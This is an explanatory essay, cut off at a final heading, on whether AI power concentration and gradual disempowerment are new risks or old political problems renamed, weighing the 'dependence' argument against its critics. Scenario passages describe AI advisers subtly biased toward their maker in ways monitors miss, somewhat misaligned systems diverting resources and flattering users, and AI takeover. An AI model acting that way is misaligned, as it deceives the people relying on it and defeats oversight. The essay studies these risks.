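# Whether AI power concentration and disempowerment are new risks or old political problems renamed

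## What the dispute is about

AI power concentration and gradual disempowerment are two risks that some researchers attribute to advanced artificial intelligence. AI power concentration means AI enables a small group, such as a firm, a government or a faction, to gain power that others cannot check. Gradual disempowerment means people in general gradually lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI takes over the roles they used to fill, without any single seizure of power. Over the past few years, both have joined lists of catastrophic AI risks that used to consist mostly of weapons, accidents and machines that escape human control.

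People disagree about whether power concentration and disempowerment belong on the list of AI risks. Monopoly, mass surveillance, inequality and government by experts are all much older than AI, and so is the study of them. Some critics conclude that AI safety researchers have rediscovered politics and given it a new name. Others, whose main worry is human extinction or a takeover by AI systems, would rather keep politics off the list. The usual answer is that every earlier ruler and owner needed other people's work and cooperation, and AI might end that need.

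### A few people or no people

*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, illustrates the first risk with a detailed fictional scenario. In 2029 an American company called Apex AI builds a system that does AI research as well as human scientists can, and its models begin to improve very fast. The US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a classified council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue and unemployment is rising. The president then tries to block Apex's merger with a rival, which would give the merged firm 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The council's models forecast economic collapse if he does, and his proposal is dropped. Those models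 run on Apex's technology and are biased towards its interests, too subtly for less advanced systems to detect. By 2035 the executives could take over the council outright but don't need to.

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives a concrete story of the second risk, although Davidson is a sceptic who wrote it to make the strongest case for the idea. In the story, about twenty leading AI companies compete, several geopolitical blocs build their own systems, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt them into products. The systems are somewhat misaligned, meaning that their goals differ from what people want, but they do not seek power, and using them still brings a competitive advantage. People get used to AI that spends part of its resources on its own aims, and they come to defend this. They also prefer products that flatter them and play down where things are heading. A few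 sensible people hold on to their investments, but they have to use the same flawed systems to keep their share. Humanity's share of the world's resources keeps shrinking, and no dictator or tycoon ends up in control.

The two stories differ in who ends up with power, which is a few executives in one and no people at all in the other. Speed does not reliably distinguish them, despite the word "gradual", because the Apex story takes six years and involves no coup. Bales makes a similar distinction in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. He describes three cases, in which a human group uses AI to seize power, AI makes the world too complex for people to understand and shape, or the AI systems themselves take over. Gradual disempowerment is closest to the second.

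The two risks overlap, though. Davidson thinks the most convincing stories of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or end with power in a few human hands, so he treats the idea as a useful lens and not as a separate risk. The people who run the leading states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers (if alignment works), a great deal to lose and only a few counterparts to bargain with, and he finds it hard to see how they would drift into powerlessness. In notes he calls very rough, he guesses that the disempowerment of everyone, with alignment solved, is about ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Gradual disempowerment differs from power concentration only at the last step, when the remaining few lose power as well. Ordinary workers and voters lose influence in both, for much the same reasons, so evidence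 about wages, taxes or armies usually bears on both.

### How the two risks joined the lists

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) cites older accounts of AI catastrophe, some from before 2010, that mostly feature AI systems seizing control quickly. Later work considered misuse and accidents alongside misalignment. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorted the risks into malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. It placed concentration of power under malicious use, as the last hazard listed, after bioterrorism, deliberately released AI agents and persuasive AI.

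Hendrycks and colleagues present power concentration as a possible side effect of guarding against another risk. Governments that fear terrorists with AI might increase surveillance and restrict the technology to a trusted minority, which might then never give up control. Hendrycks and colleagues also point out that a regime with enough AI would not need millions of willing functionaries, and that an AI system does not die as dictators do. Later writers have emphasized both points. Their chapter on the AI race covers mass unemployment and dependence on AI systems. Most of the ingredients of power concentration and disempowerment had therefore been described by 2023, under other headings.

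The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the technology industry, used the same phrase that year. It argued in 2023 that AI is "fundamentally about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech", and it repeated the line two years later in *Artificial Power*. The institute meant existing companies and the markets they already dominate, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues meant, at the extreme, a regime that might never fall. Much of the later quarrel comes from this double meaning.

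In 2024 a United Nations advisory body listed power concentration among the risks of AI. In January 2025 the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho opened *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* by complaining that fears of malicious superintelligence and killer robots had overshadowed the political and economic risks. The gradual disempowerment paper appeared the same month. Its conference version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025), argues that even incremental improvements in AI could weaken human influence over the economy, culture and states, with no abrupt takeover. The 80,000 Hours profile, published later, ranked extreme power concentration among the most pressing problems in the world but counted only a few dozen people working on it. By 2026 AI developers had taken up the subject too. *PowerBench* (2026), which tests how far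 language models help users who want to shift power, cites an Anthropic policy against assisting the illegitimate concentration of power and an OpenAI policy against eroding civic participation.

Surveys suggest that the category is now well established, but they need careful reading. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 experts on 24 risks. The experts rated power centralisation among the five most severe. On average, they gave it an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies carry on as they are, and 11% if they take pragmatic precautions. However, the item they rated was "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", and its description includes growing inequality. A financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe.

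*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) proposes a definition with three conditions. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, they must severely disempower a majority of people, and the new order must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. An expert could easily give the survey item a high rating and still find this scenario far-fetched. The European panel in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) shows the same gap. Of the panellists, 55% were especially concerned about concentration of power as a risk to democratic societies, while several said that near-term and mid-term harms worried them more than long-term existential risk.

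### Two critiques and a reply

The renaming critique holds that these AI risks are long-standing political and economic problems under a new label. The economist Krugman (2026) takes a related view in a primer mostly about American oligarchy since the 1980s. He sees power as already concentrating when AI arrived, and expects the existing oligarchy to channel AI in destructive directions.

The dilution objection is that counting such problems as catastrophic AI risks blurs the category and draws effort away from preventing extinction or AI takeover. Its proponents argue that a category covering everything AI does to politics no longer singles out the events from which humanity could not recover. They can still accept that AI will make the rich richer and the police stronger, that this is bad, and even that it is new.

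The main reply, the dependence argument, is that ordinary people have influence partly because rulers and owners need their labour and cooperation, and that AI could end that need. A group has this kind of influence, called leverage, when others would lose something if it withdrew its work, taxes, obedience or support. In the 80,000 Hours version, once machines do all the economic and military work, strikes and uprisings lose their force because people have nothing left to withhold.

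The two critiques object to the same entries on the same lists, but in practice they call for opposite responses. A renaming critic usually wants more attention paid to concentrated power, through competition law, trade unions and data protection, where people have worked on the problem for decades. A dilution objector would leave the problem to those people so that AI safety researchers can concentrate on keeping AI systems under control. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp make nearly the reverse of the dilution objection. They complain that talk of superintelligence draws attention and money away from existing imbalances of power between corporations, governments and the communities that AI affects.

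Both optimists and pessimists about AI risk make arguments about power. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning of speakers on both sides of the debate, finds seven pessimists who warn that concentrated AI power will enable authoritarian control. Four optimists say the real risk of AI is that it amplifies social and economic harms, and eight say the danger comes from human misuse rather than autonomous machines. These optimists point to human power to play down the risk from the machines themselves.

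Answering one critique may not answer the other. If AI does remove a limit on power that no earlier technology touched, the renaming critic is wrong, but the dilution objector could still object, because a new problem can be modest. Old problems can also be catastrophic. The Khmer Rouge, as 80,000 Hours points out, murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, without using computers. Novelty and severity therefore need separate arguments, and the dependence argument is mainly about novelty.

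### What would count as new

Stead and Hobbs accept that authoritarian regimes and monopolies are familiar and already do severe harm. The question is what AI adds, and five more specific questions help to answer it.

1. Is the cause new? On its own this is weak evidence, because new technology has moved power around many times. 80,000 Hours gives the examples of the printing press, which helped shift power from the church towards city merchants, and factory machines, which shifted it from landowners to capitalists. What may set AI apart is that it could automate many kinds of work at once.
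2. Does AI remove a check that earlier cases left standing? A check is anything that lets others limit a powerful person or organisation, such as a court, a rival firm, an election or a soldier who may refuse an order. A mill owner who replaced hand spinners still needed people to run the machines, and those people could strike. Stead and Hobbs suggest that AI could make both the workforce and the ruler's inner circle of generals and senior officials dispensable.
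3. Are scale and speed different? Speed matters because institutions have a pace of their own. An election every four years is not much of a check if the balance of power changes within months.
4. Can the loss be reversed? The worry here is lock-in, in which a distribution of power or a set of values becomes so secure that nobody can later change it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, set a useful burden of proof. Handing decisions to AI is not yet permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Anyone who predicts permanence has to explain how those ways back would close.
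5. Do the old remedies still work? Jess Whittlestone, in *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, suggests that if the ultimate danger of job loss is human disempowerment, the right policies probably look quite different from many of today's proposals. Society might, for instance, keep some jobs in politics, the economy and infrastructure in human hands. Income support can replace a wage, but it gives nobody anything to withhold.

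These questions give the phrases "different in degree" and "different in kind" fairly definite meanings. The difference is one of degree if AI concentrates power further or faster than before but the old checks, however strained, still work. A technology company that controls 90% of a market instead of 60% is a bigger problem of a known type, and a regulator can still break it up. The difference is one of kind if AI removes a check that earlier concentrations of power left in place, so that remedies that rely on it fail however much people strengthen them. An army of machines that obeys one person would be an example, because no appeal to the soldiers' conscience could stop it.

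The second question therefore matters most, and the fifth is its practical side. Differences in scale and speed normally count as differences of degree, unless events move too fast for a check to operate. Reversibility matters whether or not the cause of a loss is new, because a loss that nobody can undo is worse than one that lasts a generation. The dilution objector has the most reason to listen on this point.

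People tend to lose leverage gradually, as a government comes to need fewer taxpayers or a firm fewer engineers, so there may be no particular day on which a difference in degree becomes a difference in kind. Much of the argument is also conditional. *Extreme power concentration*, a post on the forum LessWrong that shares its title with the 80,000 Hours profile, assumes that AI reliably does what its operators want and that engineers have solved robotics. Its conclusions could follow from those assumptions even if the assumptions never come true. 80,000 Hours itself accepts that capabilities may level off, that competitors may catch up with the leader, and that ordinary regulation may spread the gains. Whether AI would remove a check on power is a separate question from whether it is doing so now, and the answers may well differ between a market, a tax office and an army.

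## The argument that fears of AI are fears of capitalism and bureaucracy

Proponents of the renaming critique disagree about which old problem AI safety researchers have renamed. Some say it is capitalism, some say it is large impersonal institutions of every kind, and some say it is the ordinary way new technology spreads through an unequal society. The complaint about bureaucracy would still apply to a government ministry that built and ran its own AI, but the complaint about capitalism would not.

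### Corporations as the machines people fear

The best-known version comes from the science fiction writer Ted Chiang. In 2017 Elon Musk illustrated the danger of AI with a hypothetical system that is told to pick strawberries and destroys civilisation to cover the Earth in strawberry fields. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Chiang (2017) suggested that technologists find this plausible because they already know organisations that behave this way. Every startup would like to grow exponentially and destroy its competitors until it has a monopoly. The strawberry machine lacks insight, by which Chiang means the ability to step back and ask whether one's course of action is a good idea. The people who run corporations have that ability, but the market doesn't reward them for using it. One of his examples is Uber, which wanted more drivers with new cars, so it persuaded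 people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings.

Chiang thinks the people who warn about AI are sincere, but that their fears reveal more about them than about AI. He rejects the idea that technology companies spread the fear to distract from their own conduct, partly because Mark Zuckerberg had every reason to issue such warnings but was complacent about AI. Chiang was far more worried about the market dominance of Google, Facebook and Amazon.

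The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied in 2018, in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He accepted that corporations and future AI systems could both pursue one goal relentlessly and ignore everything else that people value. Everyone at Facebook knows that people enjoy friendships offline, yet the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. But he argued that resembling something real doesn't make a thing imaginary. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, and nobody infers from this that fusion power will never exist. He also argued that the psychology of technology billionaires can't explain where the fear of AI came from, because the theory originated with the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, before Silicon Valley took an interest.

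Alexander is right about the logic, although some of his readers objected that Chiang was really writing about capitalism and using AI to examine it. But Alexander's reply defends the claim that AI systems acting on their own are a risk. When people worry that a company will use AI to gain unchecked power, they are worried about the company itself rather than using it as an analogy, and Chiang shares that worry.

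Chiang made the point more generally in 2021. In the podcast interview *Ted Chiang*, Klein asked him why many people fear that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Chiang answered that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism", and that the same is true of most technologies. He proposed imagining that the whole world worked like Denmark, with universal health care, child care and perhaps a basic income. He thought people would then fear new technology much less, because they mostly fear that companies will use it to cut costs by laying them off. The thought experiment changes the institutions but keeps the technology the same, so if most of the fear disappears, the institutions were its source.

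Klein had asked about extinction, though, and Chiang answered about layoffs. The Denmark test supports his remark only for harms that a safety net can soften. (An AI that killed everyone would kill the Danes too.)

The test has a deeper problem when the worry is about power, because it assumes that Danish institutions would stay in place whatever AI did. Carvalho points out that advanced economies built their welfare states to stave off the upheaval and threat of socialist revolution that came with industrialisation. If AI ends the mutual dependence between owners and workers, he argues, elites will have reason to undo reforms such as public education and no reason to support a basic income. If he is right, a Danish welfare state would protect people from AI only while owners still depended on workers.

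### Markets and bureaucracies as older relatives of AI

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi compared AI to more than capitalism. In *Behold the AI shoggoth* (2023), they argued that language models are akin to markets and bureaucracies, which are much older. The title comes from a horror novel by H. P. Lovecraft in which artificial servants called shoggoths rebel against their makers. People in the technology industry had adopted the monster as an image of what is hidden behind a friendly chatbot.

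*AI as Social Technology* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, develops the idea. It defines a social technology as a systematic way of reorganising relations between people. Markets, bureaucracies and democracies are social technologies, and each allows millions of strangers to coordinate although none of them can grasp the whole. They do this partly by coarse-graining, which means replacing a complicated reality with a description that keeps only a few of its features. Prices, census categories and opinion polls are coarse-grainings.

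Their best example is the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. A national market could work only if buyers trusted grain they had never seen, so the trade sorted it into a few broad grades. The grades ignored variation within each grade, and the owners of the grain elevators, the big storage warehouses, profited from this. Suppose first-grade grain has to score at least 80 out of 100 for quality and second-grade grain at least 60. An elevator owner pays the first-grade price for a load that scores 90 and the second-grade price for a load of the same size that scores 70. He mixes them and sells the whole lot, which averages 80, as first grade. One farmer got the second-grade price for grain that sold as first grade, and the other got nothing extra for the higher quality that made this possible. The farmers felt robbed, but they struggled to organise against a system that seemed technical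 and was rigged in ways that were hard to explain.

A language model is a coarse-graining of an enormous body of text, and the system that recommends videos on social media works with a coarse-graining of its users. Farrell and Shalizi expect AI to produce winners and losers, as the grain grades did, and expect the losers to have similar trouble saying what has happened to them. They allow that AI might matter as much as markets or bureaucracies have. But they date the real "Singularity", the moment when technology transforms human life, to the Industrial Revolution, and they treat AI as a later stage of it.

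Farrell and Shalizi doubt an assumption behind many forecasts of power concentration, that AI would carry out a leader's orders exactly. They quote Dean Ball, later the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, who predicted that executives would say "jump" and up to millions of AI agents would ask "how high?". They think he misunderstands what officials do. An agency's goals often conflict, as when the US War Production Board had to weigh military needs against civilian ones, and no algorithm can settle objectively how much of one to give up for the other. Information also gets corrupted on its way to the top. When Chinese leaders judged provincial officials by economic growth, the officials doctored the growth figures. If the leaders turn to reports written by language models, officials can doctor the documents that the models read. Farrell and Shalizi make a "hesitant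 bet" that bureaucracies equipped with AI will be harder to control than either enthusiasts or critics expect.

The obvious reply is that markets and bureaucracies have so far consisted of people, who can refuse. Alexander's remark about Facebook can support either side, because if a company is made entirely of human beings, they can resign, strike, leak documents or deliberately carry out an order badly. An AI agent that misunderstands an order has not objected to it. Farrell and Shalizi give good reasons to think that rulers with AI would often be badly informed, but this makes rulers less competent without necessarily giving anyone else power over them. In their own example from Maoist China, the central authorities took the crops on the basis of exaggerated provincial harvest statistics, nobody could stop them, and more than 30 million people starved.

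### Inequality as a normal harm of technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but remained tools. They expect AI's transformation of society to take decades, because adoption is slow and uncertain, and they expect its downsides to resemble those of earlier technologies in capitalist societies, such as inequality. The essay lists concentration of power, mass surveillance and support for authoritarian rule among the large-scale risks that fall short of catastrophe. Narayanan is blunter in his slides for a talk of the same title: "Worry about unchecked capitalism, not superintelligence".

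Narayanan and Kapoor's central claim about AI as a normal technology is that it does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it. Individuals, companies and governments therefore have many opportunities to shape the outcome, even if AI systems begin to improve themselves. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains that they don't use "normal" to mean harmless or dull, though readers often take it that way. A monopoly can be normal in their sense. The journalist Derek Thompson, summarising their view, says that new technologies normally create bubbles, winner-take-all markets and powerful monopolies.

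*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 rebuttal to Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that they are too quick to infer continuity with the past from gradual effects. Effects may arrive gradually, at least at first, and still lead to something new. This is a serious objection in the case of disempowerment, because those who predict it expect it to be gradual, so slow adoption is as consistent with their forecast as with business as usual. Slow adoption would give people more time to respond, but also more time to get used to each step.

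Narayanan and Kapoor contradict the dependence argument more directly. They expect a growing share of people's jobs to consist of controlling AI, which would leave control mainly with people and organisations. If that is right, owners would still need many workers, who could withhold their labour. Carvalho is less confident. When industrial machines took over manual tasks, people moved to work that required intelligence, but he suspects there may be no more advanced work to move to once machines compete at that too. Calling AI normal doesn't settle which forecast is right. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, control could still rest with a fairly small number of people.

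### Separating technology from incentives

The security technologist Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders draw the distinction between AI and capitalism most carefully. Their *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (August 2026) cites Chiang with approval and divides AI's problems into two kinds. When an AI system lacks context, mixes up facts or falls for stupid tricks, the problem is technological. Who benefits from AI, who pays for its energy and whether its developers steal from publishers are questions about incentives in a capitalist system.

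Schneier and Sanders's main example is an AI assistant for a doctor. It might save her time, which she could spend listening to patients and explaining things more fully. Or the managers of the practice might give her five times as many patients and fire the other four doctors. The assistant is the same in both cases, and they conclude that market incentives, rather than technology, determine which happens.

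The example shows that technology doesn't dictate its own use. The managers' incentives led them to fire the four doctors, but they could not have done so before the assistant existed, because nobody else could have treated the doctors' patients. The example also shows how a difference in degree could become a difference in kind. After the firings, the whole practice depends on one doctor, so she could close it by going on strike. If the assistant improved enough to replace her as well, there would be no doctor left to strike, even though the managers' incentives had not changed.

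Schneier and Sanders acknowledge that capitalism and technology shape each other. Sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear, shows how hard it can be to separate the two. They class sycophancy as a technological problem but blame it on developers who choose to train models that please people. As an example of AI built under other incentives, they cite Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions produced using public computers, hydropower and data licensed for the purpose. Apertus is good evidence that AI development doesn't require private profit, but much weaker evidence that public ownership would spread power, since a state that owned the best AI and also commanded the police would itself be a worry.

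### What the versions have in common

Despite their different targets, these writers rely on roughly the same argument:

1. People fear that AI will concentrate wealth, destroy jobs and produce decisions that nobody can appeal against. Companies, markets and bureaucracies already do all of this.
2. The institutions that use a technology, more than the technology itself, determine which harms it does.
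3. AI will not disable the means by which people have restrained those institutions in the past.
4. Therefore the fears are really about the institutions, and society should respond by reforming them.

The critics argue mostly for the first two steps. They often leave the third unstated, although Farrell and Shalizi support it with their bet about bureaucracy, and Narayanan and Kapoor with their forecast about work. The dependence argument is directed against the third step, so someone could agree with nearly everything Chiang says about corporations and still reject the conclusion.

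The conclusion combines three claims that need separate evidence: that the cause is the same, that the remedy is the same, and that talk of AI risk is misleading.

Many people on both sides accept that AI power concentration has the same cause as older concentrations of power. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who expects rich people to use AI to replace workers and adds, "That's not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system". Hinton also warns that AI could escape human control, so he evidently doesn't think capitalism accounts for every danger. Carvalho describes the pressing problem as "Humans vs Humans", but he also thinks AI could remove a check that capitalism has always left in place. "Capitalism" is also too narrow a name for the cause, because a one-party state with no shareholders could use AI to entrench itself.

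The claim about remedies is harder to defend. Schneier and Sanders want governments to tax and redistribute profits, enforce antitrust law, make companies pay for the environmental damage they do and give corporations duties to more than their majority shareholders. They acknowledge that these reforms are not specific to AI. Carvalho, too, considers competition policy a critical tool, although he also wants changes to political institutions. But each remedy needs somebody strong enough to impose it and keep it in force. A government can break up an AI company if it can manage without that company's help. Redistribution lasts if the people who receive the money can punish a government that stops paying it.

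There is some evidence for the third claim, about misleading talk. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that treating AI as a single scapegoat obscures structural causes such as labour exploitation, and the need for antitrust law and worker protection. Narayanan warns in his slides that many proposed defences against superintelligence would themselves concentrate corporate and government power. Farrell and Shalizi think speculation about human-level AI helped inspire DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut back the US federal administration. One of them asked a person close to the project whether firing so many experts would harm national security, and was told that it didn't matter, because human-level AI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of the jobs anyway. This is a single anecdote, and they concede that the cuts had many causes, but it shows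 how an inflated idea of AI can serve as a reason to dismantle institutions.

These complaints are mostly about the idea of AI as an independent being with its own plans. They do less to weaken warnings about AI power concentration, which by definition concern the people who would hold the power. The word "capitalism" can also mislead if it suggests that whatever restrained industrial capitalism will work again.

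An old problem can also become too severe for its old remedies while remaining the same kind of problem. Industrialisation was disruptive enough to require a welfare state, but Carvalho compares the worst outcome of AI to the devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism. He mentions the samurai as a milder precedent. They were the most skilled swordsmen in the world, and they lost their place in Japanese society once conscripted peasants with modern rifles could defeat them, though the new army still needed people to carry the rifles.

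## The argument that AI ends the powerful's dependence on people

Japan's rulers could do without the samurai because they had peasants to conscript, but they couldn't do without the peasants. The dependence argument generalises from cases like this. Written out in full, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Companies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people to work, fight, pay taxes, obey and pass on ideas.
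2. This need gives people leverage, on top of whatever they achieve by voting or by choosing what to buy.
3. AI can take over the roles that people fill.
4. Competition favours organisations that replace people with AI over those that don't.
5. Organisations therefore lose a reason to serve people's interests.

Even if AI ends a government's dependence on its citizens, the government might still look after them out of principle, out of habit or because courts require it. Anyone who predicts disempowerment therefore also has to show that these reasons are too weak, and much of the disagreement is about whether they are.

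### Votes, purchases and being needed

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statement of the argument. It extends the term "alignment", which normally describes whether an AI system does what people want, to whole institutions. It argues that economies and states are fairly well aligned with what people want, partly because people steer them through explicit controls such as elections, boycotts and strikes, and partly because these institutions can't function without human labour and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think this second, implicit source of alignment may matter more, and that people overlook it because "we have never seen its absence".

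The argument's economic example is coffee, which people can reliably buy because farmers, agricultural scientists, lorry drivers and baristas all do their jobs, mostly out of self-interest. The customers can pay mainly because they do useful work too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and the labour share, the part of an economy's income paid to people for their work, has stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI did the work, wages would stop supplying most of that spending, and unions would have little bargaining power. People might still live comfortably on investments or a basic income while making a smaller share of economic decisions. In a worse case, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy until some people couldn't afford necessities. Economists' models differ on whether wages would collapse.

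Davidson objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If the systems did earn wages, governments could tax those wages. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper with Kulveit, answered this kind of objection in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He said that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth. He admitted that he had no conclusive story about how people would lose their property, and that they might keep collecting a small rent forever. Davidson's objection is a good one against the claim that everybody loses, but it doesn't show that people whose only asset is a job would be protected.

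The argument about the state is similar. Governments have needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues, following the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, think this need pushed them towards broader rights. A state that wants skilled workers and a motivated army has reason to build schools and give people a say. They think investment in education and the rule of law helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies within two generations. They also note that oil-rich states, which need their citizens' taxes less, tend to answer to them less, and that officials and soldiers can refuse orders. Duvenaud said that "life can only get so bad when you're needed", since even the North Korean government has to feed its farmers and soldiers.

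### When need gives people leverage

Life can get very bad even for people the powerful depend on. Mao's government depended on the peasants whose crops it took. Slaveholders depended on the people they enslaved, who had almost no say over their own lives. Dependence doesn't automatically give people leverage, and a formal model helps to explain why.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models a bargain between humanity and an AI population. If AI remains a tool, the second party is whoever controls it. Suppose that this party cares nothing for everyone else. It will then agree to leave them as well off as they were before AI only if

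x < (1 − θ) + γ,

where x is the share of resources that people need to be that well off, θ is the fraction of full output that AI can produce without them, and γ is the fraction of output that they could destroy if bargaining failed.

Suppose people need 30% of all resources. If AI can produce 60% of full output alone, human cooperation adds the other 40%, which is more than people need, so a deal is possible. Once AI can produce 80% alone, cooperation adds only 20%, and no deal is possible unless people can also do damage. If they could destroy another 15% of output, their cooperation would be worth 35% and a deal would be possible again. A deal would still not be certain, because a tough enough bargainer can hold people to less than they need.

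In the model, if several identical groups can provide what AI needs, they undercut one another, and each ends up with no more than it would have had without a deal. This is true however badly AI needs what they supply. Mohseni concludes that leverage requires a chokepoint, meaning something that the other side cannot get elsewhere, and gives a coalition of suppliers as an example. In a related result, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) reports that AI systems' reliance on people to restore them after failures keeps them cooperative only if people favour the cooperative ones when choosing what to restore.

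The second premise doesn't follow from the first. Workers whom an employer can replace one at a time can gain leverage by organising. Critics who see these risks as old political problems renamed are right that whether workers may organise is a political question. But organising only helps workers if the employer has no one and nothing else to do the work.

### Culture without human carriers

Culture is the most original part of the argument and the least tested. Kulveit and colleagues treat it as an evolutionary process in which beliefs, customs, stories and art compete to spread, whether or not they benefit anyone. Until now, these have depended on people to spread them. A craft or a way of settling disputes spread partly because it helped the communities that adopted it, and a belief that badly damaged its community tended to disappear with it. Duvenaud's extreme example is the Cathars,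 a medieval Christian sect that he describes as rejecting both violence and sex. The sect died out, though a crusade against it was a major cause.

AI could weaken this constraint even if nobody intended it to. AI companions offer more patience and affection than other people do, and AI can produce songs and essays cheaply. As more of culture passes through AI, ideas that AI systems easily process and repeat would gain an advantage, even if they did people no good. Change would also speed up. People took decades to become wary of spam and online radicalisation, and they might have much less time to learn to resist new threats. In the most serious case, an ideology could ruin its human followers and still survive because AI systems keep spreading it.

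The only concrete case Kulveit and colleagues describe in detail is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these accounts entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies, including Llama 3.1, could then adopt the character after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues see this as an early example of a cultural pattern that spreads because machines reproduce it easily, though they grant that it did little harm. But Sydney became famous because people found it fascinating, so its spread is also a fairly ordinary example of culture responding to human demand.

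Davidson argues that even if AI produces most of culture, people will decide what sells as long as they still have most of the money. He adds that people whom AI exploited would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing. He accepts that culture would no longer be constrained, as it has been in the past, by the need to keep people alive and productive. His objection also relies on people keeping their wealth, so it is only as strong as his argument about the economy.

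Human culture could stay lively while losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues draw a comparison with many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures remain marginal within modern states. This loss of influence could also begin before AI replaces anybody. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. Those teams might win because they are more efficient, even if their work expressed different values from the work of people alone.

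AI would be only one cause of this. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that the old selection pressure on culture had already weakened as societies grew richer and merged into one global culture. Unlike the printing press or television, AI would add a carrier of culture that isn't human.

### Projects that need thousands of people

Rose Hadshar said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that anyone who wants to stage a coup, invade a country or run Amazon needs a great many people to go along with it, and that this limits how extreme the project can be. According to her earlier 80,000 Hours profile of extreme power concentration, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon takes 1.5 million to run. Somebody has to convince these people that what they are doing is good, or at least acceptable, but a small group with enough AI could skip that step.

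The Manhattan Project is an awkward example because most of its workers didn't know they were building an atomic bomb, so they could hardly object. Large workforces restrain their leaders only if the workers know what they are working on and can afford to leave. Still, a secret is hard to keep when 130,000 people are involved, and a project with no human staff has no workers who could leak it.

Hadshar also describes labour as an asset that nobody can confiscate. Forced labour is an exception, though it still requires people to guard the labourers. Even a billionaire can't convert money into unlimited labour, because people have particular skills and refuse certain jobs, organisations become unwieldy as they grow, and raising more workers takes a long time. The owner of an AI system can copy it as fast as money and computing power allow, so wealth would translate into power more directly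 than it does now. This is a forecast about better AI. If AI had stopped improving at the time of the interview, Hadshar would have expected only moderate concentration of power, within the range already seen in history.

### Democracy as a passing phase

*Is democracy a fad?* (Garfinkel, 2021) applied similar reasoning to elections four years before the gradual disempowerment paper. States have existed for about five thousand years, and nearly all of them were dictatorships until the last two centuries. Trends that last a couple of centuries often reverse, as the spread of democracy in ancient Greece did.

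Garfinkel explains the recent rise of democracy with a theory from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, which holds that industrialisation gave elites less to fear from democracy and made resisting it riskier. Landowners had good reason to fear democracy, because voters could fairly easily divide up an estate. A car factory is harder to divide, its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere, and he benefits when taxes pay for schools that educate his workers. Refusing reform became more dangerous because people had crowded into cities and served in mass armies, and unrest could disrupt long supply chains.

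Full automation would reverse both changes. Strikes and draft resistance would achieve nothing, and machines might put down protests. Elites would also have more to lose from elections, because a large class of people living on welfare would probably demand heavy redistribution. On this account, elites would have a motive to take power from ordinary people, which is worse than losing interest in them. Garfinkel would bet against democracy in the long run, but he warns that theories of this kind are very hard to confirm, and that this one leaves out culture and can't explain many historical cases on its own.

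Duvenaud similarly argues that governments tolerate civil liberties such as free movement and protest partly because people have to get to work and most are too busy to block roads all day. He thinks that if 30% or 40% of people had nothing but free time, a state could not survive that much agitation and would crack down. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, noticed a tension in the idea that people would lose political power because they had become so good at making trouble. In Mohseni's terms, they would have lost the leverage that comes from work but kept the leverage of disruption, at least until machines did the policing.

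### Which premises are history and which are forecasts

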